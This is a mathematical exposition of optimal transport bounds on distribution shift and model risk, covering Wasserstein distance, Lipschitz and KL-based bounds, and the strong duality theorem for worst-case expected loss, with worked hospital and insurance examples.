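# Optimal transport bounds on distribution shift and model risk in learning systems

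## Distribution shift, model risk and the cost of moving probability

Optimal transport is the mathematical study of the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution of mass into another. Applied to probability, it gives a distance between distributions. Two distributions are close if turning one into the other requires moving only a little probability, or moving it only a short way. This distance is useful because many of the numbers people rely on, such as a trained classifier's error rate or an insurer's chance of going broke, are averages under some probability distribution. If the distribution is wrong, the average is usually wrong too, and a limit on the error in the distribution gives a limit on the error in the average.

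Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that generated a model's training data and the one on which people use the model. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to read chest scans from its own patients and tests it on scans it held back. If a second hospital with older scanners then buys the model, those tests don't guarantee the same error rate there. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) name medical imaging and the perception systems of self-driving cars among the areas where distribution shift can substantially degrade performance. They add that the standard way of training, which minimises average loss on the training data, offers no protection against it.

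*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the example of an insurer that wants to compute its ruin probability, the chance that claims exhaust its reserves. The insurer may have enough past claims to build a detailed model of its reserves, but calculations about their whole path over time are hard. The modeller therefore substitutes Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that makes the calculations tractable. The resulting probability is precise, but it describes Brownian motion rather than the insurer's reserves. Model risk is the error that such a substitution introduces into a computed figure, and it can arise even when the pattern of claims stays the same.

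Both problems have the same form. Let $P$ be the analyst's baseline distribution (the test scans, or the Brownian motion) and $Q$ the distribution that actually holds. Let $f$ be the quantity to average, either the loss on a scan or a function equal to 1 on paths that end in ruin and 0 on the rest. The analyst reports $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$ but cares about $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$. Since $Q$ is unknown, the analyst asks how large $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ can be over all distributions $Q$ near $P$, which requires a definition of "near".

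### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

The definition starts from a ground cost $c(x, y)$ for moving one unit of probability from point $x$ to point $y$. The cost must be nonnegative, equal zero when $x = y$, and satisfy a mild continuity condition. The analyst is otherwise free to choose it, and later sections discuss how to choose it well.

A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $Y$ on its own has distribution $Q$. It doubles as a moving plan, with $\pi(x, y)$ the amount of probability that goes from $x$ to $y$. Each plan has an expected ground cost, and the transport cost is the lowest one available:

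$$T_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(X, Y)],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$. Often the ground cost is a power of a metric, $c(x, y) = d(x, y)^p$ with $p \ge 1$. (A metric is a distance in the everyday sense: symmetric, zero only between identical points, and never shortened by a detour.) The $p$-th root of the transport cost is then the Wasserstein distance $W_p(P, Q)$, itself a metric on distributions with finite $p$-th moments. For $p = 1$ the root changes nothing, and $W_1$ is simply the least average distance that the probability has to travel.

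In a small example that can be worked by hand, each scan is described only by its noise level, which is 0, 1 or 3. At the first hospital, 50% of scans have noise 0, 30% have noise 1 and 20% have noise 3. At the second, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The ground cost between noise levels $x$ and $y$ is $|x - y|$. A coupling is a 3 × 3 table of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to the first hospital's shares and whose columns add up to the second's.

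One legitimate plan ignores the structure and spreads the probability at every starting point across the destinations in proportion to the second hospital's shares. It costs 1.38. But most of that movement is pointless. The second hospital has 0.2 too little at noise 0 and 0.2 too much at noise 3, relative to the first, so it is enough to move that 0.2 and leave the rest alone:

| From (first hospital) | To noise 0 | To noise 1 | To noise 3 | Total |
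|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Noise 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Noise 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

The transport cost of this plan is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. Average noise is 0.9 at the first hospital and 1.5 at the second. Moving one unit of probability a distance of one raises the average by at most one, so every plan has a transport cost of at least $1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6$. The minimum cost is therefore $W_1 = 0.6$.

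Another plan with the same cost moves 0.2 from noise 0 to noise 1 and a different 0.2 from noise 1 to noise 3, for a total of $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$. The two plans no longer tie if the ground cost is $|x - y|^2$, which penalizes long moves more heavily. The single long move then costs $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$, while the two shorter ones cost $0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.0$, which is the minimum, so $W_2 = 1$. The optimal plan therefore depends on the ground cost as well as the distributions.

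### The Lipschitz shift bound

The argument about average noise was a special case of a general theorem. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if its value never changes faster than $L$ times the distance moved, that is, if $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, d(x, y)$ for every pair of points. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \left( \mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathbb{E}_P[f] \right).$$

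The left side is the smallest average distance moved under any plan that turns one distribution into the other. The right side is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions. In the hospital example, $f(x) = x$ attains this maximum, 0.6.

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain where such a formula comes from by imagining an outside contractor who buys probability at $x$ for $g(x)$ and sells it at $y$ for $f(y)$. The owner will accept only if this never costs more than moving the probability without the contractor, so $f(y) - g(x) \le c(x, y)$ for every $x$ and $y$. Under that constraint, the contractor's profit, $\mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathbb{E}_P[g]$, cannot exceed the cost of any transport plan. The hard part of the theorem is proving that, with the best prices, the profit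 equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives a short proof that the two price lists can be reduced to one when the ground cost is a metric $d$. For a given $g$, the highest selling price the constraint allows at $y$ is the minimum of $g(x) + d(x, y)$ over all $x$. Each $g(x) + d(x, y)$ is 1-Lipschitz in $y$, and so is their minimum, so the contractor can use only 1-Lipschitz selling prices without reducing the profit. For such an $f$, the lowest buying price the constraint allows at $x$ is the maximum of $f(y) - d(x, y)$ over all $y$, which equals $f(x)$ because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. The two price lists therefore coincide, and the formula follows.

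Now take a loss $\ell$ that is $L$-Lipschitz. Dividing it by $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz, the duality applies to $\ell / L$ and to its negative, and multiplying back gives

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \right| \le L \cdot W_1(P, Q).$$

This is the simplest transport bound on distribution shift. Suppose the hospital's model misreads 5% of scans at noise 0, 10% at noise 1 and 30% at noise 3. The steepest rise is 10 percentage points per unit of noise, so $L = 0.1$. The error rate at the first hospital is 11.5%. The bound limits the second hospital's rate to at most 17.5%, and the true rate is 16.5%. The bound assumes that the error rate at each noise level is the same at both hospitals. If the patients or their diseases also differ, the points $x$ must describe those differences and the distance must include them.

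*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves the upper bound in a few lines without duality. Under any coupling, the gap in expected loss is the average of $\ell(Y) - \ell(X)$, which is at most $L$ times the average of $d(X, Y)$, and minimizing that average over all couplings gives the bound. Duality shows that the bound cannot be tightened for Lipschitz losses as a class, because some loss in the class comes arbitrarily close to it. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss of an ordinary trained model in its new environment by $L \cdot W_1$ plus a remainder that covers sampling error. They also construct an example where the linear dependence on the size of the shift cannot be improved.

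The bound has two weaknesses, both from $L$. First, $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, so one steep region determines the constant used for the entire space, including parts where the loss is nearly flat. Second, some functions have no finite $L$. The function behind the ruin probability jumps from 0 to 1 between a path that barely survives and one that barely fails, and those two paths can be arbitrarily close, so the Lipschitz bound is useless to the insurer. The next section presents a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy that covers such functions too.

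### Comparison with KL divergence

Before transport costs became common in this work, the usual measure of nearness was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point. For distributions on finitely many points,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

with an integral of the log likelihood ratio in the general case. If $Q$ puts any probability where $P$ has none, the divergence is infinite.

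KL divergence also gives shift bounds, and these require no smoothness. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap in expected loss is at most the range of the loss times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the two hospitals, the divergence is about 0.124 and the error rates span 25 percentage points, so this bound allows a rise of 6.2 points, close to the 6.0 allowed by the transport bound.

If the second hospital's worst scanners produce noise of 3.1 instead of 3, $W_1$ goes from 0.60 to 0.64, but the KL divergence goes from 0.124 to infinity because the first hospital never recorded a scan at exactly 3.1. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of this example, with all of $P$ at a single point $x$ and all of $Q$ at another point $y$. The only coupling moves everything from $x$ to $y$, so $W_1 = d(x, y)$. The KL divergence is infinite however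 close the two points are.

Even when KL divergence is finite, it can rank distributions in an unhelpful order. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare the grey-level histogram of a photograph that has lost contrast with the histograms of the true photograph and of a version too dark to make out. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true photograph and 2.33 for the dark one. Anyone who guards against every histogram within a KL divergence large enough to include the true one therefore has to guard against the dark one as well. $W_1$ reverses the ranking, with 30.7 for the true photograph and 84.0 for the dark one. Losing contrast shifts each pixel's grey level only somewhat, so probability has to move a relatively short distance to undo it. KL divergence ignores this distance because it uses only the ratios of probabilities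 at the same grey level, and so takes no account of level 100 being closer to level 101 than to level 250.

The problem is worse for the insurer. Real reserves drop when a claim arrives and climb between claims, while a Brownian path fluctuates at every scale. Blanchet and Murthy point out that the likelihood ratio between Brownian motion and any piecewise smooth process is not well defined. They also consider diffusions, a family of continuous random processes that includes Brownian motion. Every diffusion at finite KL divergence from a baseline diffusion has the same volatility as the baseline, so an analyst cannot use KL divergence to account for error in the volatility estimate.

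Zhu and colleagues still recommend KL divergence, or its relatives, when the two distributions already overlap well and when the space has no useful geometry. Blood groups have no such geometry, because no group is "nearly" another. An analyst could set the distance between any two different groups to 1, but $W_1$ then reduces to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so optimal transport adds nothing. It also takes longer to compute. Exact methods for two sets of $N$ points take time that grows roughly as $N^3 \log N$, whereas the KL divergence between two histograms takes one pass.

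Likelihood-based measures also have a statistical advantage. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues reports that when the baseline is a sample of independent observations, neighbourhoods based on the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ give, in large samples, the least conservative valid upper confidence limits on an expected loss. This is a good reason to prefer likelihood ratios for handling sampling error, where the data come from the distribution of interest, but a weak reason when the distribution itself may change, for example at a hospital with different scanners.

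### Ambiguity sets and the radius

An ambiguity set is the set of distributions against which the analyst computes a worst case. The one that matters most here is the transport ball, which contains every distribution within transport cost $\delta$ of the baseline:

$$\mathcal{B}_\delta(P) = \{\, Q : T_c(P, Q) \le \delta \,\}.$$

The radius of the ball is $\delta$. Some authors bound the Wasserstein distance $W_p$ instead of the transport cost, and their radius $r$ corresponds to $\delta = r^p$ here. When the ground cost is a metric, the Lipschitz bound gives a worst-case expected loss over the ball of at most $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + L\delta$.

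In the hospital example, the formula gives a bound of 17.5% for a radius of 0.6. Moving all the noise-1 scans to noise 3 attains this bound, at a transport cost of exactly 0.6. For a radius of 1.0 the formula gives 21.5%, but if noise can take only the three listed values, the true worst case is about 20.8%. Once all the noise-1 scans have moved to noise 3, the rest of the radius can only be used to move noise-0 scans, which raises the error rate less per unit of transport cost.

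Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the decision, or the setting of a model's parameters, whose worst expected loss over the ambiguity set is smallest. According to Li and colleagues, a small radius may leave the true target distribution outside the ball, while a large one covers more shifts but makes the decision more conservative.

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, asking for a map that sends each bit of mass to a single destination. Such a map may not exist. For example, no map can turn one lump at $x$ into two half-lumps at $y_1$ and $y_2$. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich replaced maps with couplings, which can split mass, and this made the problem a linear programme. In a 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues credit Georg Pflug and David Wozabal with the first study of ambiguity sets based on transport costs, in 2007. Pflug and Wozabal used these sets to choose investment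 portfolios when asset returns have finitely many possible outcomes.

### Systems that act over time

So far the model has made one prediction at a time, and its output has had no effect on the next input. A robot arm that picks up blocks is different, because each movement changes what it has to deal with next. The standard description has a state $s$ (the positions and velocities of the arm and the block), an action $a$ (a displacement of the gripper, and whether to open or close it), and a transition law $p(\cdot \mid s, a)$, the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. A reward $R(s, a)$ scores each step. A policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the distribution of actions in each state; the letter is the customary one and has nothing to do with couplings. The value function is the expected total reward from a given starting state,

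$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s \right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The occupancy measure turns this back into an ordinary average. It is the discounted distribution of the state-action pairs that a policy visits. If $q_t(s, a)$ is the probability that at step $t$ the system is in state $s$ and the policy picks action $a$, then

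$$\rho_\pi(s, a) = (1 - \gamma) \left[\, q_0(s, a) + \gamma\, q_1(s, a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s, a) + \cdots \right].$$

The factor $1 - \gamma$ gives the occupancy measure a total mass of 1. The policy's expected return, meaning its value averaged over starting states, is then $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[R] / (1 - \gamma)$. By the Lipschitz bound, if the reward is $L$-Lipschitz in states and actions, the returns of one policy in two environments differ by at most $L / (1 - \gamma)$ times the $W_1$ distance between its two occupancy measures. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that multiplier is $100L$, so a small difference in occupancy can change the return substantially. Engineers rarely know how far apart the occupancy measures are. At best they have some idea of how wrong the transition law might be over a single step, and an error in one step changes which states the policy reaches in all the later ones.

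## The worst expected loss within a given transport cost

Blanchet and Murthy replace the Lipschitz bound with an exact answer. For a baseline distribution $P$, a ground cost $c$ and a radius $\delta > 0$, they study the largest expected loss over the whole transport ball:

$$I(\delta) = \sup \left\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[f] : T_c(P, Q) \le \delta \,\right\}.$$

The supremum is the least upper bound, which is the maximum if some $Q$ attains it. It runs over every distribution in the ball, so the problem has infinitely many unknowns. Their theorem turns the problem into a minimisation over a single number.

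### What the theorem assumes

The points $x$ and $y$ must belong to a Polish space. Such a space has a distance with the following property. If the points of a sequence eventually get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence converges to a point in the space. The space must also contain a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Finite sets, the real line and ordinary $n$-dimensional space are all Polish. So is the space of paths that an insurer's reserves might follow over a year, and Blanchet and Murthy need this generality to cover it.

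The ground cost must be positive whenever $x$ and $y$ differ. The mild continuity condition is lower semicontinuity, which means that if $x_n$ approaches $x$ and $y_n$ approaches $y$, then $c(x, y)$ is no larger than the limit of the costs $c(x_n, y_n)$. The cost can therefore drop suddenly at a limit but cannot jump up. It need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality, so an analyst can assign a higher cost to moving probability from $x$ to $y$ than from $y$ to $x$.

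The loss $f$ must be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value can jump up at a limit but not down, and its absolute value must have a finite mean under $P$. A function that equals 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere meets both conditions if the set contains its boundary. The theorem therefore covers the ruin probability, which a later section works out.

### An upper bound for every price

Choosing a distribution $Q$ in the ball and a minimum-cost plan for transporting $P$ to $Q$ amounts to choosing a coupling $\pi$ of a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ has distribution $P$ and the expected cost is at most $\delta$. The distribution of $Y$ is otherwise unconstrained. We maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Y)]$ over these couplings.

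Now take any number $\lambda \ge 0$ and any function $\phi$ such that $\phi(x) + \lambda c(x, y) \ge f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. For every coupling $\pi$ that meets the budget,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(X)] &= \lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(X)] \\
&\ge \lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Y) - \lambda c(X, Y)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Y)] + \lambda\left(\delta - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(X, Y)]\right) \\
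&\ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Y)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $X$ has distribution $P$ under $\pi$. The second uses the condition on $\phi$, and the third regroups terms. The fourth holds because the plan's transport cost is at most $\delta$ and $\lambda \ge 0$. The expression at the top does not depend on $\pi$, so it is an upper bound on the expected loss under every plan that meets this limit, a result known as weak duality.

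A smaller $\phi$ gives a tighter bound, and the smallest one that the condition allows is

$$\phi_\lambda(x) = \sup_{y} \left\{ f(y) - \lambda c(x, y) \right\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ can be read as a penalty on each unit of transport cost. Then $\phi_\lambda(x)$ is the highest loss, after subtracting the penalty, that an opponent can achieve by moving a unit of probability from $x$ or leaving it there. Leaving it there incurs no penalty, so $\phi_\lambda(x)$ is never less than $f(x)$.

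### Strong duality

Weak duality leaves open whether the best of these bounds is any good. Blanchet and Murthy prove that it is exact:

$$I(\delta) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ \sup_{y} \left\{ f(y) - \lambda c(X, y) \right\} \right] \right\}.$$

Some $\lambda^*$ always attains the minimum. The only distribution on the right-hand side is the baseline, which the analyst knows and can usually sample from, so there is no need to search over distributions. The analyst instead searches for the worst place $y$ to move each sampled point $x$, and searches over the single variable $\lambda$, in which the objective is convex. The search over $y$ can still be hard, because the theorem does not guarantee that $f(y) - \lambda c(x, y)$ is easy to maximise.

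The Lipschitz bound is a special case. If $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz and the ground cost is the distance $d$, set $\lambda = L$. Moving from $x$ to $y$ then raises the loss by at most $L\,d(x, y)$, which equals the penalty $\lambda\,d(x, y)$, so $\phi_L(x) = f(x)$ and the formula gives $\mathbb{E}_P[f] + L\delta$. Other values of $\lambda$ may give a tighter bound. For the hospital's classifier at a radius of 1.0, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the Lipschitz figure of 21.5%, while $\lambda = 1/12$ gives the true worst case, 20.8%.

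### An example: from 0.50 to 0.72

Let $X$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the loss be $f(y) = y^2$, and let the ground cost be $c(x, y) = (x - y)^2$, where $y$ can be any real number. The expected loss under the baseline is 0.50, and the radius is 0.02. The loss has no finite Lipschitz constant on the real line, so the simple bound gives no information.

For a given price, the inner problem is to maximise $y^2 - \lambda(x - y)^2$. If $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the expression grows without limit as $y$ increases from the starting point $x = 1$, so those prices give an infinite bound. If $\lambda > 1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

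$$y = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}\,x, \qquad \phi_\lambda(x) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}\,x^2.$$

The point 0 stays where it is and the point 1 moves outward. Averaging over the two points leaves one function to minimise:

$$0.02\,\lambda + 0.5\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}.$$

Its derivative is zero when $(\lambda - 1)^2 = 0.5 / 0.02 = 25$, so $\lambda^* = 6$. The bound is $0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72$. At $\lambda^* = 6$, the point 1 moves to $6/5 = 1.2$. Moving half of the probability a distance of 0.2 has a transport cost of $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$, the maximum allowed. The new expected loss is $0.5 \times 1.44 = 0.72$, so this distribution attains the bound.

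| Price $\lambda$ | Where the point 1 moves | Cost of the move | Upper bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 1.040 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 0.725 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 0.770 |

Every row gives a valid upper bound, even when the move exceeds the transport cost limit. A rough guess at the multiplier on transport cost can be good enough, because using 5 instead of 6 makes the bound only 0.005 too high. The expected loss of any plan within the limit is a lower bound. An analyst with one bound of each kind can use the gap between them to limit the error, without solving either problem exactly.

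### Reading off the worst case

The derivation of weak duality contains two inequalities, and a plan attains the bound at $\lambda^*$ exactly when both become equalities. The inequality in the second line becomes an equality if the plan sends each $x$ only to points $y$ that maximise $f(y) - \lambda^* c(x, y)$. The one in the fourth line becomes an equality if

$$\lambda^*\left(\delta - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(X, Y)]\right) = 0.$$

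If $\lambda^*$ is positive, a worst-case plan must therefore use the whole budget. If $\lambda^*$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the probability to wherever the loss is highest, and some of the budget may be left over. At the first hospital, moving every scan to noise 3 costs $0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 = 2.1$, so the worst-case error rate is 30% for any radius of 2.1 or more.

When each $x$ has only one maximiser, the worst-case plan is unique and is a map, such as $x \mapsto 1.2x$ in the example above. With ties, the plan may have to split the probability at a single point. At a radius of 1.0 the hospital's price is 1/12. A noise-1 scan nets $0.30 - 2/12 \approx 0.13$ if it moves to noise 3 and 0.10 if it stays, so all of those scans move. A noise-0 scan nets 0.05 either way. Moving the noise-1 scans leaves 0.4 of the budget, which is enough to move about 0.13 of the probability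 from noise 0 to noise 3. The rest of the noise-0 scans stay.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that if the baseline puts equal weight on $N$ data points and a worst case exists, then there is one in which at most one data point splits in two and every other either moves whole or stays in place. This worst case occupies at most $N + 1$ points and is easy to inspect, because each point comes from an identifiable observation.

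### Losses that outgrow the cost

The bound can be infinite. Suppose the example keeps its squared loss and its budget of 0.02, but the ground cost becomes the plain distance $|x - y|$. Moving a probability of $0.02/r$ from 0 to a distant point $r$ has a transport cost of 0.02 whatever $r$ is, but it adds $(0.02/r) \times r^2 = 0.02r$ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as $r$ increases. With $r = 100$, a probability of 0.0002 adds 2, and with $r = 10{,}000$, a probability of 0.000002 adds 200. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives this construction for a baseline that sits entirely at 0, and it works for every positive radius.

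Gao and Kleywegt express the condition as a growth rate. For a ground cost $d(x, y)^p$ and any fixed point $x_0$,

$$\kappa = \limsup_{d(y, x_0) \to \infty} \frac{f(y) - f(x_0)}{d(y, x_0)^p},$$

the largest ratio of extra loss to transport cost that persists at great distances. If $\kappa$ is infinite, so is the worst-case loss at every positive radius. If it is finite, the worst-case loss is finite too, and $\lambda^*$ is at least $\kappa$, since at any lower price the opponent would profit without limit from distant moves. With squared loss and squared distance, $\kappa = 1$, which is why prices below 1 were useless in the example. On a bounded space the problem cannot arise, and Gao and Kleywegt set $\kappa$ to zero by convention.

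Blanchet and Murthy give a version for general ground costs. The bound is infinite if the ratio $f(y) / (1 + c(x, y))$ is unbounded above in $y$ for every starting point $x$ in a set with positive probability under $P$.

When the bound is infinite, the ball contains distributions with arbitrarily large expected loss, so the duality is not at fault. If the transport cost is plain distance and the loss is squared, even a small budget lets a little probability mass move far enough into the tail to make the expected loss arbitrarily large. The remedy is a ground cost that grows at least as fast as the loss, or a justified limit on where the data can fall. Gao and Kleywegt advise against choosing an order $p$ too low to make the growth rate finite, which still leaves many costs to choose from.

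### When no distribution attains the bound

Even when the bound is finite, there may be no distribution that attains it. In Blanchet and Murthy's example, the baseline puts all its probability at 0, the loss is $1 - e^{-y}$ for positive $y$ and zero otherwise, and the ground cost is $|x - y| / (1 + |x - y|)$. This cost is always below 1, so every distribution is within a radius of 2. The loss is also below 1 at every point, so no distribution has an expected loss of 1, but moving the probability further to the right brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 1. The supremum is therefore 1. In the dual problem, $\lambda^* = 0$ and the set of maximisers to which the probability should move is empty.

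Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the limit on transport cost binds. The baseline again puts all its probability at 0, the ground cost is $|x - y|$, and the loss is $\max(0, y - 1)$. With a radius of 1, moving a tenth of the probability to 10 gives an expected loss of 0.9, and moving a hundredth of it to 100 gives 0.99. The supremum is 1, but no distribution reaches it, because the loss at any point other than 0 is less than the transport cost from 0 to that point.

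In both examples, the plans that approach the bound send probability to infinity. This cannot happen on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded set in $n$-dimensional space, and Blanchet and Murthy prove that a worst case always exists there. On all of $n$-dimensional space, Gao and Kleywegt show that a worst case exists if the minimising $\lambda^*$ is strictly greater than the growth rate $\kappa$. The squared-loss example satisfies this condition, with $\lambda^* = 6$ and $\kappa = 1$. They also give exact conditions for the borderline cases.

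The bound is correct even if no distribution attains it, but the analyst then has no single worst-case distribution to examine or use in a stress test. The analyst can instead use a distribution whose expected loss is within a small margin of the bound. As the margin shrinks, such a distribution may put a tiny probability on an implausibly remote outcome, which is a reason to ask whether the ground cost of moving probability that far is too low.

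### From compact spaces to general ones

Escaping probability is also the main obstacle in the proof of strong duality. Blanchet and Murthy start with a compact space and a continuous ground cost. In this case, Fenchel's duality theorem, a standard result in convex analysis, equates the lowest upper bound over $\lambda$ and $\phi$ with a maximum over measures on pairs $(x, y)$. The maximum includes only measures whose first marginal is $P$ and whose expected cost is at most $\delta$, since otherwise some choice of $\phi$ or $\lambda$ would make the penalty infinite. These measures are exactly the transport plans allowed in the original problem.

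If the ground cost is only lower semicontinuous, the proof approximates it from below by an increasing sequence of continuous costs, each of which has a worst-case plan. By compactness, some subsequence of these plans converges, and the limiting plan's transport cost under the original ground cost is still within the allowed amount. Because $f$ is upper semicontinuous, the expected loss cannot drop in the limit, so the limiting plan attains the bound.

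A general Polish space need not be compact. In Kantorovich's original problem this does little harm, because both marginals are given and probability has nowhere to escape to. Here the problem fixes only the first marginal. Blanchet and Murthy get round this by taking one plan at a time:

1. Take any plan $\pi$ that starts from $P$ and has a finite expected cost and a finite expected loss. It need not meet the budget. Choose growing compact sets $S_n$ such that at most $1/n$ of the plan's probability involves points outside $S_n$, and this remainder contributes at most $\delta/n$ to the cost.
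2. Solve the problem inside $S_n$ with the slightly smaller radius $\delta(1 - 1/n)$, where the compact result applies. Stitch the solution to the part of $\pi$ that lies outside. The combined plan costs at most $\delta$, so the value inside $S_n$ can exceed $I(\delta)$ only by an amount that vanishes as $n$ grows.
3. Let $n$ grow. The result is the desired inequality, except that the supremum over $y$ covers only the region where $\pi$ has its starting points and destinations.
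4. Vary $\pi$. A minimax theorem allows the supremum over plans and the minimum over prices to change places. For each fixed price, there are plans that send every $x$ nearly to its best destination, so the restricted supremum approaches the full one.

The dual value is therefore no larger than $I(\delta)$. Weak duality already showed that it is no smaller.

### Three founding papers

Three groups proved versions of this theorem at about the same time. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's paper came first, in 2015. Blanchet and Murthy posted theirs in 2016, and by their account Gao and Kleywegt's independent paper followed within days.

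| | Baseline | Ground cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | A sample, with equal weight on each point | A norm, so the distance is $W_1$ | A maximum of finitely many concave functions |
| Blanchet and Murthy | Any distribution on a Polish space | Any lower semicontinuous cost that is zero only when $x = y$ | Upper semicontinuous |
| Gao and Kleywegt | Any distribution on a Polish space with finite $p$-th moment | A metric to the power $p \ge 1$ | Upper semicontinuous |

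Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make the narrowest assumptions and get the most practical result. With $N$ data points $x_i$ and a loss that is the maximum of $K$ concave pieces $\ell_k$, the dual problem is to minimise $\lambda\delta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$, where each $s_i$ must be at least as large as

$$\sup_y \left\{ \ell_k(y) - \lambda \lVert y - x_i \rVert \right\}$$

for every piece $k$. Each piece is concave, and subtracting a multiple of the distance keeps it concave, so this inner problem has no false peaks. A second application of duality replaces it with a finite list of convex constraints. The whole problem becomes a finite convex programme, which standard software can solve. If the pieces are linear, the data live in a polytope and the norm is the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinates, it is a linear programme. Before this, the best available method relied on global optimisation,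 with heavy computation and no guarantee of finding the true worst case. Their programme remains useful when the pieces are not concave, since its value is still an upper bound.

Gao and Kleywegt contribute a proof that constructs the near-worst distributions explicitly. The table of $\lambda$ values illustrates the idea. Sending each point to its best destination has a transport cost above $\delta$ when $\lambda$ is slightly below $\lambda^*$, and a transport cost below $\delta$ when $\lambda$ is slightly above it. Some mixture of the two plans therefore has transport cost exactly $\delta$. As the two values of $\lambda$ approach $\lambda^*$, the expected loss of the mixture approaches the dual value. A separate construction covers the case where $\lambda^*$ equals the growth rate and no lower $\lambda$ is available.

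Blanchet and Murthy's version allows the widest choice of ground cost. They also questioned the generality of Gao and Kleywegt's proof, which they read as assuming that closed balls are compact. That assumption is false in spaces of continuous paths, which Blanchet and Murthy use in their applications. A later comparison by Zhang, Yang and the same Gao describes the two results as similarly general. The dispute has no practical effect for data described by finitely many numbers.

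### A shorter proof

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid most of this machinery by treating the worst-case loss as a function $I(\delta)$ of the radius $\delta$. This function never decreases, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. It is also concave. Given a plan for each of two radii, with transport cost no greater than that radius, an equal mixture of the two plans has a transport cost no greater than the average radius, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. The worst-case loss at the average radius is therefore at least the average of the worst-case losses at the two original radii.

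At any positive radius, a finite concave function of one variable equals the minimum of the straight lines that lie on or above it. The lowest such line with slope $\lambda$ has the intercept

$$\sup_{\delta' \ge 0} \left\{ I(\delta') - \lambda\delta' \right\} = \sup_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Y) - \lambda c(X, Y)],$$

where $\pi$ now ranges over plans that start from $P$ and have no budget. Without a budget to link them, the starting points separate, and the best plan moves each $x$ to wherever $f(y) - \lambda c(x, y)$ is highest. The intercept is then $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda(X)]$, and minimising over slopes gives the duality formula.

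The delicate step is the separation, which exchanges a supremum over plans for a supremum at each point. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds at every positive radius if and only if this exchange is valid for every positive Lagrange multiplier. The exchange can fail only if the pointwise choices cannot be combined measurably into a valid plan. The formula therefore does not require the semicontinuity assumptions, and the ground cost may be infinite for some moves, which lets an analyst forbid them.

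The dual formula can fail when the radius is exactly zero. Suppose the baseline distribution puts all its mass at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst expected loss is 0 at radius zero, but it is 1 at any positive radius because all the mass can move a small distance away from 0. The dual formula gives 1 in both cases. This loss is not upper semicontinuous, and without that assumption the worst expected loss need not approach the baseline loss as the radius shrinks to zero.

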